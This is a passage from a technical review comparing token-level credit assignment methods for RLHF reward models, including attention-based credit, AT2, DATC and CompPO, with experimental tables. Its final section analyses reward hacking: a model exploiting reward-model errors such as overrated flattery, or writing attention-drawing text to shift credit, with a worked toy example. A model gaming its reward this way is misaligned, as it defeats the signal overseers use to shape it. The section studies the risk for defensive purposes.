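These problems concern one fixed way of reading attention, and the full set of weights may contain better information. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls attention patterns "partial observations" of the computation inside a model. It cites experiments in which researchers intervened on particular heads and found identifiable effects on the output. But those experiments tested individual heads, while ABC averages all the heads in a layer.

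Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, built a method that learns how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient and calculates a token's importance as

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $\alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to token $i$, averaged over the output tokens, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. Plain averaging makes all the coefficients equal. ABC's choice amounts to equal coefficients in the last layer and zero everywhere else.

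AT2 learns the coefficients from erasures. For each training text, the team repeatedly hid a random subset of the tokens (half, on average) by blocking all attention to them, and recorded how probable the model's original output remained. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total importance of the visible tokens correlated as closely as possible with those probabilities (after a transformation that spreads out values near 0 and 1). Training used 2,000 texts with 32 erasures each, or about 64,000 passes through the model, but applying the learned coefficients to a new text requires no erasures.

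Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models answered questions about a supplied text or summarized it, and AT2 estimated which parts of the text had influenced each sentence of the output. In another, a reasoning model generated intermediate thoughts before its answer, and AT2 estimated which thoughts had influenced the answer. They checked the estimates by erasing the five highest-ranked parts and by comparing the predicted and actual effects of random erasures.

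AT2 consistently did better than both plain averaging and the gradient. It did about as well as fitting a separate formula to each text, which takes at least 32 erasures per text. AT2 took less than half the time of a single forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Plain averaging was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the three models. For example, when that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, AT2 highlighted the words relevant to the answer, while plain averaging gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

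For Phi-3.5-mini, the largest learned coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, and for the other two models they were spread throughout the layers, so they don't support a special role for the last layer. Coefficients learned on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. This would matter in preference training, where the responses change as the language model learns.

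Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied nearly the same method to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, hid random sets of them, and learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples. These are results for two of their models, averaged over five kinds of task:

| Source of the scores | Qwen3-VL: agreement with erasures | Qwen3-VL: drop after erasing top five | GLM-4.1V: agreement with erasures | GLM-4.1V: drop after erasing top five |
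|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The agreement columns show the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. Random scores reach 0.31, which is surprising because unrelated rankings should average about zero. This is probably because the random scores are all positive, so hiding more regions always lowers the predicted total and usually lowers the actual probability too. If so, average attention's 0.40 is only slightly better than counting the hidden regions.

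The drop columns show a similar pattern. Erasing the five regions with the highest average attention reduced the log-probability of Qwen3-VL's output by 0.29, about three times as much as erasing random regions but less than a third as much as erasing the five chosen by the learned coefficients. Using the learned coefficients added almost no time, as scoring ten tokens of output took 0.024 seconds with them, 0.020 with average attention and 2.8 with the gradient.

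Both studies measured what influences a model's own output, so their results may not carry over to a reward model. One known limit of AT2 would matter less for a reward model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" probably attends to words relevant to both, so its attention doesn't show which words favoured the choice it made. A reward model outputs one number instead of choosing between words. The other main limit they describe would still apply. AT2 adds up separate effects, so it can't represent a combination such as "not dull".

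AT2 would also only partly solve the problem that attention weights have no sign. Its coefficients can be negative, but each belongs to a head, not a token, so a head that attends equally to "superb" and "dull" pushes both scores in the same direction. AT2 could tell the words apart only if different heads attended to good and bad wording, and neither team tested whether a reward model has such heads.

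### Attention and the words people highlight

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a model to combine attention heads, but the goal is agreement with people. The model, ExpNet, is a small neural network that predicts whether a person would mark a word as a reason for the correct label. Its inputs are the attention weights between that word and BERT's classification marker, the token from which BERT makes its prediction. ExpNet uses the weights in both directions from each of the 12 heads in the last layer, which gives 24 numbers per word.

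Mihaila compared ExpNet with 13 other methods, including random marking, on film reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). For each test, ExpNet learned from the other two datasets. The scores are F1, which balances finding the words people marked against marking others by mistake:

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
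| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Raw attention matched people's choices about as well as SHAP and LIME on the film reviews, and better on hate speech. Rollout scored below random marking on the film reviews, and it also did worse than last-layer attention in AttentionPO.

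These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Mihaila prefers human agreement as a standard, partly because removing words creates unnatural text and a model can compensate for a missing word. ExpNet had an advantage by that standard because it was the only method that learned from examples of words people had marked.

The CoLA column deserves little weight. Random marking beat every method except ExpNet there, probably because of how Mihaila turned the scores into highlights. For each of the other 12 methods, Mihaila marked the 15 highest-scoring tokens. CoLA's sentences are short, so those tokens would often cover nearly the whole sentence, whichever method ranked them. That would explain why those 12 methods all scored between 0.32 and 0.36.

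ExpNet's results suggest that averaging heads wastes information. Using only the attention from the classification marker to each word, the direction ABC uses, ExpNet scored 0.397, 0.391 and 0.484, beating raw attention on all three datasets. The other direction isn't available in a left-to-right reward model, where earlier tokens can't attend to the last one. But credit based on ExpNet would go to the words a person would mark, whether or not they influenced the reward model, so it would be more a new source of human feedback than an explanation of the existing score.

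### Where reward models attend

Measurements of an actual reward model suggest that markers absorb a great deal of its attention. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained one on Anthropic's comparisons and recorded how it divided its attention when scoring a response. The figures below are percentages, rounded:

| Layers | Marker at the start | Marker after the prompt | Text of the prompt | Response |
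|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 36 | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| 5–8 | 49 | 40 | 5 | 6 |
| 17–20 | 44 | 37 | 13 | 7 |
| 25–28 | 33 | 27 | 20 | 20 |

The two markers took at least 60% of the attention in every group of layers. The response got 20% in layers 25–28, the latest layers reported, and 13% or less in the other groups. If the same pattern holds in the model's final layer, ABC keeps about a fifth of the attention, rescales it to 100%, and splits the entire score among the words in proportion. A small difference between two words' original weights then becomes about five times as large.

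The attention on the markers may be useful, because the marker after the prompt comes late enough to have gathered information from the whole prompt, and the last token could be reading a summary there. We can't tell from the weights alone whether the marker holds a summary or is an attention sink.

*SCAR* gives an example of the same ambiguity within a response. The language model wrote about film scenes that were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "deeply powerful and moving story". ABC assigned a significant part of the reward to the closing full stop and almost none to important words earlier in the sentence. SCAR assigned +4.0 to "moving", +2.2 to "powerful" and +0.8 to the full stop, with negative rewards for parts of the opening phrase.

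BERT's late heads also favour full stops, so this full stop may have been an attention sink. It may instead have held the model's summary of the sentence, in which case ABC identified the position that mattered but credited the wrong word. A developer could distinguish these cases by checking how much the value vector at the full stop added to the score.

Koo and colleagues found that methods other than attention can also favor the end of a response. In one response from the UltraFeedback data, almost all their ways of shaping the reward, including those based on SHAP and LIME, gave importance to the final token. They suspect that this happens because the reward model is trained through its output at that token. Hiding the token could therefore disturb the score whatever the response contained. Its measured effect might then be a faithful account of how the model produces a score without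 showing which words deserve credit. However, SCAR gave the end marker exactly zero in the film example.

### Retraining the attention

Dou and colleagues were concerned that the reward model made too little use of the prompt. They cut more and more of the prompt, starting from its beginning, and measured how often the model still picked the preferred response. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.5% with 90% of the prompt removed, and to 61.8% with 97% removed. They concluded that the model had learned to score responses mostly without using the prompt.

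The result of this erasure test on a preference reward model broadly agrees with the small share of attention the prompt received. But the test removed large blocks of the prompt, not words from the response, so it can't show whether attention ranks the response's words correctly. The team also found that the relevant part of a prompt tends to come near its end, which they removed last, and the final 10% of a long conversation may contain the whole question.

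A separate test supports their concern more directly. They paired scenarios so that the better of two responses in one was the worse in the other. The reward model failed to change its preference in 81% of cases.

Their remedy, AttnRM, changes what the reward model attends to during training. GPT-4o first identifies which segments of the prompt matter for judging the responses. Training then maximises

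$$\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big) + \beta Z - \gamma J$$

where $Z$ is the average attention score on the relevant segments, before the softmax, and $J$ measures how unevenly it is spread. Without the last term, the model tended to attend strongly to a few tokens that were useful only on the training data. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each term and have nothing to do with the $\beta$ in ABC.

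Average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7% on four sets of comparisons unlike the training data. The team then used each reward model to train language models with PPO, and GPT-4o compared their responses to 100 prompts per task. On summaries, where the prompt contains the text to be summarised, the AttnRM version won 62 comparisons and lost 29. It won 38 and lost 22 on helpfulness, and 36 and 20 on harmlessness. With so few prompts, chance could just barely explain the last two leads.

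In one example, the ordinary reward model gave a response about planning meals for a plant-based diet 3.06 and AttnRM gave it 2.89 when the user had asked for tips on switching diet. When the question was instead about reducing environmental impact, the ordinary model still gave the same response 2.91, but AttnRM gave it 1.57.

These results show that a training objective applied to attention can change a reward model's scores, apparently for the better, but not that the resulting weights are faithful. A model could attend more to a segment even if the value vectors there added almost nothing to the score. AttnRM also concerns only attention to the prompt, which ABC discards. Adapting it for ABC would require labels showing which parts of each response mattered, and a developer with those labels could use them directly as credit.

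### Swaps inside two reward models

A direct test would erase or replace tokens in a response, or swap the attention weights on them, and compare the resulting changes in the reward model's score with the original attention weights. No study found so far has done this for a preference reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists the main ways researchers interpret trained reward models. Some change an attribute of a response, such as its tone, and check whether the preference changes. Others rewrite responses to estimate an attribute's causal effect, or search the model's internal activity for interpretable features. None of the listed methods tests attention weights.

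In the closest experiment, Nadaf compared direct contributions with causal effects in two published reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The direct contributions are the terms $w\cdot a_\ell$ and $w\cdot m_\ell$ in the formula at the start of this section. To measure the causal effects, Nadaf ran the model on a preferred response, replaced the full output of one attention or feed-forward step with its output for the rejected response, and recorded the change in score.

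Some of the direct contributions support Chan's choice of a late layer. Nadaf applied the scoring layer to the running total after each layer, using about 700 pairs of responses. In Skywork-Reward, the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the model. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through, with more variation between pairs. But in Skywork-Reward, the last few feed-forward steps ranked among the ten largest contributors most often, ahead of any attention component. The final feed-forward step made the top ten in at least 192 of every 200 pairs on each quality tested, in both models. These steps process information that attention has already brought to the last token, and attention weights don't show how they use it.

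The direct contributions also failed to predict the effects of the swaps. These are the rank correlations between the two across the 64 attention and feed-forward steps:

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

A useful measure would have a clearly positive correlation. On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward steps made the largest contributions, but the first two layers had the largest effects. On its correctness pair, attention in three middle layers had the largest effects, between 13 and 16 points. These results fit the objection that important information moves before the last layer. They also suggest that multiplying each attention weight by the token's contribution per unit might not be enough to make the result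 faithful.

But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, because swapping all 64 steps took about half an hour per pair. Some effects are also suspiciously large. One early swap changed the score by 30 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness was 6.4. A swap that large probably disrupted the model's processing as well as transferring the rejected response's qualities.

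Nadaf attributes the weak effects of late steps to redundancy, with other paths through the model compensating for the change. This can't fully explain a weak effect at the final feed-forward step, because no later layer can compensate. That step may have contributed about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping it would change little. The experiment therefore raises doubts about inferring causes from contributions but doesn't show how wrong such inferences are. It also tested whole steps of the model rather than individual tokens or attention weights.

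AT2's procedure could provide the missing test with few changes. A developer would hide random sets of tokens in a response, record the reward model's score instead of an output probability, and check how well ABC's shares predict the results on new responses. The comparison should include random positive shares, which reached 0.31 in the image experiments despite carrying no information about importance. It should also keep the sign of each effect, which Jain and Wallace's rankings ignored.

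## Whether the most influential tokens should receive the most credit

ABC and *SCAR* find the tokens that moved the score in different ways, but both give more reward to a token the more it moved the score. *SCAR*'s gains over ABC seem to support this rule, since its credits come from measured effects. However, how much a word influences the score is not the same as how much training on it helps. Training changes how likely the language model is to write a word, rather than adding the word to a response or deleting it. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, making that word more likely makes the alternatives less likely, and vice versa.

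In the first section's film review, "dull" scored 1.4 points lower than "adequate" would have, but if the model hadn't written "dull", it would probably have written "tedious". So although "dull" is one of the most influential words in the review, it is one of the least useful to train on.

### Comparing a word with its alternatives

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents DATC, a method that bases credit on what an update would change. DATC estimates whether the reward would rise if the language model became slightly more likely to write the token it wrote.

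Like P2T, DATC runs one backward pass through the reward model to get the slope of the reward at each token's input vector. P2T uses the slope to compare the token with a null token. DATC uses it to compare all the words that the language model could have written at that point. If $p_b$ is the probability of word $b$, $W_b$ is its input vector in the reward model and $g$ is the slope, the estimated benefit of having $b$ there is

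$$C_b = g \cdot \Big(W_b - \sum_c p_c W_c\Big)$$

A positive value means that $b$ would earn more than the language model's average choice. The credit for the word $a$ that the model wrote at position $t$ is

$$d_t = \frac{p_a(1-p_a)\,C_a - \sum_{b \ne a} p_b^2\, C_b}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. The sum covers the other candidates, whose probabilities the update also changes. If $d_t$ is positive, making the token likelier should raise the reward.

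With only two candidate words, the formula reduces to $d_t = 2p(1-p)^2\Delta/\sigma$, where $p$ is the probability of the word written and $\Delta$ is its estimated advantage over the other word. These are some invented cases with $\sigma = 1$:

| Word written | Alternative | Probability of the word written | Reward compared with the alternative | Credit $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | adequate | 0.50 | +1.2 | +0.30 |
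| superb | adequate | 0.95 | +1.2 | +0.006 |
| dull | adequate | 0.50 | −1.4 | −0.35 |
| dull | tedious | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

"Superb" is equally good in the first two rows, but it gets about a fiftieth as much credit when the model was already nearly certain to write it, because an update could hardly make it more likely.

DATC then turns these values into weights on GRPO's advantage $A$:

$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$$

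Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The tokens with the highest $d_t$ get the most reinforcement in an above-average response, and those with the lowest $d_t$ get the most suppression in a below-average one. The weights average 1, and in the main experiments each stays between 0.25 and 4. They never change the direction of the update, so training still reinforces "dull" in an above-average review, but with as little as a quarter of the usual strength.

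This approach needs no blanks or null tokens, since it compares words that the language model might have written. But it still relies on a straight-line estimate from one word's vector to another's, and it holds the rest of the response fixed. In the film review, DATC would therefore probably miss "but", which hardly affected the score itself, though it led the model to add a complaint.

### Results with preference reward models

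Hu's team tested DATC in preference training, using general instructions from UltraFeedback and published Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters. They trained two families of language model, each from a lightly trained "base" version and from its developer's instruction-tuned version. GRPO and DATC used the same settings and number of responses. The results below show GRPO first and DATC second:

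| Language model | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 10.87 → 13.35 | 37.39 → 49.57 | 28.49 → 39.31 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 13.75 → 14.43 | 72.80 → 73.66 | 73.60 → 74.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 4.55 → 11.80 | 9.73 → 12.58 | 2.83 → 5.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 19.61 → 24.73 | 21.61 → 27.08 | 8.41 → 9.35 |

DATC did better throughout but took 6% to 9% more computing time. The size of the improvement varied a lot. On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the benchmark gains were smaller than the variation between DATC's three training runs. The large gains on the base version are more convincing. The AlpacaEval figures are not adjusted for length, but DATC's responses from the base models were shorter than GRPO's late in training, so extra length is unlikely to explain those gains.

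People also preferred DATC's responses. For each of 120 prompts, seven evaluators chose the best of four anonymous responses from versions of the base Qwen model. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 17%, P2T 15% and RED 3%.

The team then changed how the same base model received its credit:

| Credit | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens (GRPO) | 10.87 | 37.39 | 28.49 |
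| DATC | 13.35 | 49.57 | 39.31 |
| DATC's weights, shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.62 | 26.99 |
| Strength of the signal without its direction | −4.02 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.40 | 29.68 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.21 | 22.30 |

The shuffled run is the control missing from the ABC and *SCAR* experiments. It used the same weights in each response but gave them to the wrong tokens, and the AlpacaEval score fell by 17 points, to below the score for equal credit. This is strong evidence that, at least on this model, it matters which tokens get the credit in preference training.

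The run without direction is harder to interpret. It replaced $d_t$ with the product of the lengths of two vectors, one for the reward's slope and one for the update, so the signal measured strength and was never negative. The formula still multiplied this signal by the advantage, which is negative for a below-average response. Training therefore concentrated on the tokens with the strongest signal in good responses and on those with the weakest signal in bad ones. The weakest signals usually belong to words that the model was almost certain to write, and repeatedly suppressing such words could easily damage its grammar. Hu and colleagues take the run's collapse as evidence that direction is essential, but it doesn't show what happens when the most influential tokens always get the largest updates.

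P2T is a fairer test of that because it uses the size of each token's effect in both good and bad responses. It did about as well as equal credit, but the bonus may have been too small to matter. If Hu's team treated the whole response as one step, the average token in a 500-token response would get only 0.1% more reward. RED's poor result contradicts its developers' findings, but they worked mainly with PPO. They saw smaller gains with RLOO, which, like GRPO, has no value network. The comparison did not include attention or Shapley values.

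Hu's team also checked whether the estimates hold when one update changes many tokens at once. DATC treats each position as if training could adjust it separately, but all positions share the same parameters. Over 100 batches, the team compared DATC's predicted gain over GRPO with an estimate based on the actual change in parameters. The two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.62, and both favoured DATC in every batch. But both used the reward model's slopes, so this doesn't show that new responses scored higher after each update.

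### When adding the sign made training worse

A common objection to attention weights is that they have no sign, so they can't separate helpful tokens from harmful ones. If this is a serious flaw, adding the sign should improve training. Wu and colleagues tried this in their mathematics experiments with P2T.

P2T's usual bonus, $\eta w_i R_s$, depends on the step's score, $R_s$, and the token's share of the influence, $w_i$, but not on whether the token raised or lowered the score. The signed version changes the bonus to

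$$\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(I_i)\,w_i\,|R_s|$$

so a token gains if its measured effect $I_i$ was positive and loses if it was negative. Average accuracy was 52.6% with signed credit and 53.8% with unsigned credit. Both beat the 50.6% from giving all tokens in a step the same score.

Wu's team suggest that the positive and negative bonuses within a step usually don't balance. For a step with a score of 0.8 and the default $\eta$ of 0.5, the unsigned bonuses always add up to 0.4. The signed ones add up to 0.16 if helpful tokens have 70% of the influence, and to −0.16 if harmful tokens do. Two steps with the same score can therefore get different total rewards, but the argument that the split can't change the best policy requires equal totals. The experiment changed the total as well as the signs, so it doesn't isolate the value of knowing which tokens helped.

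P2T's sign may also have come from the wrong comparison. It shows whether a token was better or worse than padding, but training shifts probability to other real words. A word can score better than padding and still be the worst of the model's candidate words. DATC makes the relevant comparison and holds the average weight at 1, which may be why directional information helped there. The gap in P2T's results is also only 1.2 points, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

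These results weaken the claim that signed credit is always better, but they don't justify ABC's use of unsigned credit. P2T adds only a small bonus to each step's score, so the bonus changes even a harmful token's reward very little, but ABC can give such a token the largest share of the whole score.

### Less credit for the most sensitive tokens

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) reverse the usual rule by reducing the credit of the tokens most affected by an intervention. They also worked on mathematics with checkable answers. Some training methods for such problems show the language model the right answer, or whether its solution was correct, and use the resulting changes in each token's probability to guide how they assign credit. He, Wu and Wang tested whether those changes contain the right information for assigning credit.

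The researchers told the model that each of 400 solutions was correct and brilliant, then recomputed the probability of every token. They repeated this after telling it that the same solution was wrong and terrible. Among the tokens whose probabilities changed noticeably both times, between 91% and 96% changed in the same direction. If a change in probability showed whether a token had helped, the two messages should usually have had opposite effects.

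The most affected tokens included "Wait", "Therefore", "But" and full stops. Digits and mathematical operators hardly changed. He and colleagues conclude that a large change mostly shows that the model could easily have used different wording, not that the token mattered to the answer.

Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), measures a token's sensitivity as the larger of the two changes in its log-probability. Tokens below a threshold of 0.05 start with a weight of 1, and the weights of more sensitive tokens fall gradually towards 0.8. CSCR then rescales the weights to average 1 and multiplies GRPO's advantages by them. On five sets of competition problems, it raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 71.2% to 73.3% for one with 4 billion.

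The other versions make this result harder to explain. Slightly increasing the credit of sensitive tokens also beat GRPO, though by less than slightly reducing it. Large increases hardly improved accuracy, and large reductions made training collapse. The collapse suggests that words such as "Therefore" still need training even if they contain little mathematics. Because small changes in both directions helped, some of the gain may come from uneven weights in general. Applying the same small reductions to random tokens would have tested this.

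Training collapsed when He et al. used the sign of the probability changes to decide whether to reinforce or suppress the most sensitive tokens. This reversed the update for as few as 1.5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the model was repeating words such as "the" and getting no reward.

These experiments show that a large reaction to an intervention can be a poor guide to what training should reinforce. They don't show that ABC or *SCAR* should reduce the credit of influential words, because they measure sensitivity as a change in the language model's probabilities, whereas *SCAR* measures a change in a reward model's score.

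### When the weights say little about the tokens

A method can also divide credit unevenly without useful information about the tokens. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that this is a particular risk with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. Hu's team used LoRA throughout, and Chan's team trained small added matrices on their larger models.

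According to Lafuente-Mercado, LoRA keeps the new model so close to the original that the differences in their token probabilities are tiny. A method that rescales such differences to sum to 1 may produce nearly equal weights, or it may magnify trivial differences and give almost all the credit to a few tokens.

In experiments on mathematics problems with checkable answers, three common signals concentrated credit too much, each spreading it over the equivalent of only about 5% to 7% of the tokens. The signals were how unlikely a token was, how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token, and how far its probability had moved from the original model's. The proposed alternative, Adapter-Residual Credit Assignment (ARCA), weights each token by how much the added matrices change its final vector. It spread credit over the equivalent of about a third of the tokens.

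Equal credit still gave the best accuracy on a single attempt, at 62.0%, compared with 59.0% for ARCA and 52.0% for the weights based on unlikely tokens. When each model had four attempts per problem, the uncertainty signal was best at 70.0%, followed by ARCA at 68.0% and equal credit at 67.5%. Each figure comes from one training run and 200 test problems, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

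The experiments also don't show that LoRA caused the concentration, because none of the runs trained the full model. Language models are nearly certain of most tokens they write, so weights based on unlikely tokens would be concentrated even without LoRA. A sensible spread of credit also doesn't guarantee that the right tokens get it. DATC's gains show that credit can be useful with LoRA, perhaps because DATC gets much of its information from a separate reward model that training doesn't change.

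### Attention that helps without explaining the reward

Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, use attention in training but explicitly don't treat it as an account of which tokens earned the reward. Their method, CompPO, changes how PPO passes later rewards back to earlier tokens. It replaces the fixed discount in generalized advantage estimation with a gate, $\kappa_t$, that differs from token to token:

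$$\delta_t = r_t + \kappa_t V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\kappa_t A_{t+1}$$

The gate depends on how concentrated the language model's own last-layer attention was when it wrote the token. The gate is about 0.8 if the attention went to a single earlier token and about 0.2 if it was spread evenly. A high gate lets more of the value estimated at later tokens count towards the current one. The gate doesn't depend on which earlier tokens received the attention, so CompPO couldn't use it to credit "superb" over "dull".

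Shi's team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers. CompPO reached 61.4% accuracy on problems held out from training, compared with 53.8% for GRPO, as averages of five runs each. CompPO also uses a specially designed value network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The team's controls keep that network and change only the gate:

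| Gate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computed from attention at each token | 61.4% |
| Average gate for that part of the response | 59.7% |
| The same gates, shuffled among tokens | 58.7% |
| One constant gate | 56.4% |

Attention beat the constant gate by 5.0 points. A fixed schedule based only on a token's position beat it by 3.3 points, so the attention in each particular response added the remaining 1.7. Even shuffled gates, which were unrelated to the tokens they applied to, beat the constant gate by 2.3 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from varying the gates at all, or from their average rise towards the end of a response.

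This is good evidence that a proxy can help training without being a faithful attribution. Nobody has tested ABC with either control, so its gains could have a similar source.

Other methods for reasoning tasks do give extra credit to the tokens that receive the most attention. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) look for "anchor" tokens, to which later tokens keep attending, and multiply the GRPO advantages of the top 40% by 1.5. A second version shares some of this bonus with the tokens that introduce an anchor. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* uses a method called FlowTracer to follow attention along chains of tokens from the question to the answer. It gives the same bonus to the 40% of tokens that carry the most attention along these chains.

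Both papers include a control that gives the bonus to random tokens. The control matters because the bonus makes the average update larger, whichever tokens get it. The results below are accuracies on Countdown, a number puzzle, and averages over five sets of mathematics problems. All the tasks have checkable answers.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4B model | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model |
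|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| Anchors | 60.4 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Anchors and their introductions | 63.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| FlowTracer's choice | 63.2 | 39.4 | 43.4 |

Giving the bonus to random tokens helped a little on the puzzle and hardly at all on mathematics, so attention did select useful tokens. Giving it to the 40% of tokens that received the least attention from later ones lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 33.1. These controls are better than ABC's, but they come from tasks where a later step often has to reuse an earlier number or result. Attention may not identify the important tokens as clearly when the task is to judge whether a reply is helpful.

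Both papers also report interventions on the selected tokens. Li and colleagues forced the model to write a different word and then let it continue. Changing a highly attended token left less vocabulary in common with the original continuation than changing a little-attended one (0.53 against 0.63, where 1 means identical vocabulary). In the FlowTracer experiments, blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed the final answer in 45.9% of cases, against 29.5% for random tokens. The second result is partly guaranteed, because blocking the tokens that carry the most attention removes more attention than blocking random ones. Both tests also measure influence on what the language model writes next, whereas ABC depends on what influenced a reward model's score.

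The kinds of token FlowTracer favours make its success harder to explain. With the 4-billion-parameter model, FlowTracer raised the average score from 37.1 to 39.4. Giving the bonus only to high-flow punctuation and other separators achieved 38.8, while giving it only to words and other content achieved 37.6. CSCR does roughly the opposite, moving credit away from full stops and connecting words, and it also beat GRPO. Both results could be right, because the two methods used different starting models and response lengths. But a training gain doesn't establish whether punctuation generally deserves more credit or less.

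The FlowTracer experiments also tested whether the amount of flow could set the amount of credit. Scaling updates in direct proportion to flow lowered the average to 28.7, compared with 37.1 for GRPO, because a few tokens carried most of the flow and dominated training. Smoothing the amounts helped, but the best smoothed version reached only 37.4. A fixed bonus for the top 40% of tokens worked better, but a bonus large enough to double their updates lowered the average to 33.3. Attention was therefore more useful for choosing a broad group of tokens than for setting exact shares of credit, as ABC does.

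## Whether attention-based rewards can be exploited

Reward hacking happens when a language model learns to earn more reward without writing better responses. Attention-based credit could encourage this in two ways. Every reward model overrates some responses, and if attention-based credit raises the score faster, the language model may find those responses sooner. The language model might also learn to change how the score is divided by writing text that draws the reward model's attention to particular places.

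These problems would look different to a developer. A language model that exploits errors in the score raises it while other measures of quality stall or fall, but exploiting the split may not raise the score.

### Over-optimising the score

Chan and colleagues saw no extra over-optimisation with ABC, but a thorough test would continue training well past the point where responses stop improving and measure quality with something other than the reward model. Their only check that didn't rely on the reward model was the AlpacaEval comparison of the dialogue models.

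In Koo and colleagues' comparison of attention with SHAP and LIME, the gap between reward and win rate was consistent with over-optimisation on the helpfulness data but not on UltraFeedback. Attention had a higher score and a higher win rate than the sparse reward on both datasets. The win-rate gains were small (2.7 and 3.8 points), but they give no reason to think that attention made over-optimisation worse.

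Low win rates can also come from overfitting rather than from exploiting errors in the reward model. On the helpfulness data, the sparse-reward model won only 48.7% of its comparisons with the untrained model, and Koo's team suspected overfitting. On the helpfulness questions within AlpacaEval, the same model won 56.3% (±4 points). It had apparently improved at the kind of question it was trained on and become worse at others.

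The summarisation results in *SCAR* are more worrying for ABC. Its summaries earned far more reward than the sparse-reward model's, but Gemini's choices suggested they were hardly better. Much of the extra reward may have reflected little improvement in quality, though Gemini never compared the two sets of summaries directly.

More faithful credit wouldn't prevent this kind of hacking. If a reward model overrates flattery, dividing the reward accurately among the words credits the flattering ones, and the language model learns flattery sooner. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that CompPO can amplify a bad reward as easily as a good one, especially if the features that distort the reward also dominate attention.

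*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) argues that reward models trained on comparisons often misallocate their attention, which leaves their scores open to hacking. The paper is about the score itself, but the same misallocated attention would also distort how ABC splits that score across tokens. The sparse reward is also vulnerable. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that when all tokens share one score, a few tokens with a strong influence on the reward model can dominate training.

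### Drawing attention without raising the score

Suppose a response has five tokens, and the language model is choosing the third. It can write a plain word or one that draws more attention to itself and the text after it. The response scores 4 either way. The third token and those after it get 0.4 of the attention with the plain word and 0.8 with the other. If ABC distributes the whole score by attention ($\beta = 1$), the reward-to-go at the third token is 1.6 with the plain word and 3.2 with the other.

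If the model picks each word half the time, the expected reward-to-go is 2.4, and PPO compares each choice with that average:

| Third token | Score | Attention from the third token on | Reward for the first two tokens | Reward-to-go at the third token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Attention-drawing | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | +0.8 |
| Plain | −4 | 0.4 | −2.4 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
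| Attention-drawing | −4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −0.8 |

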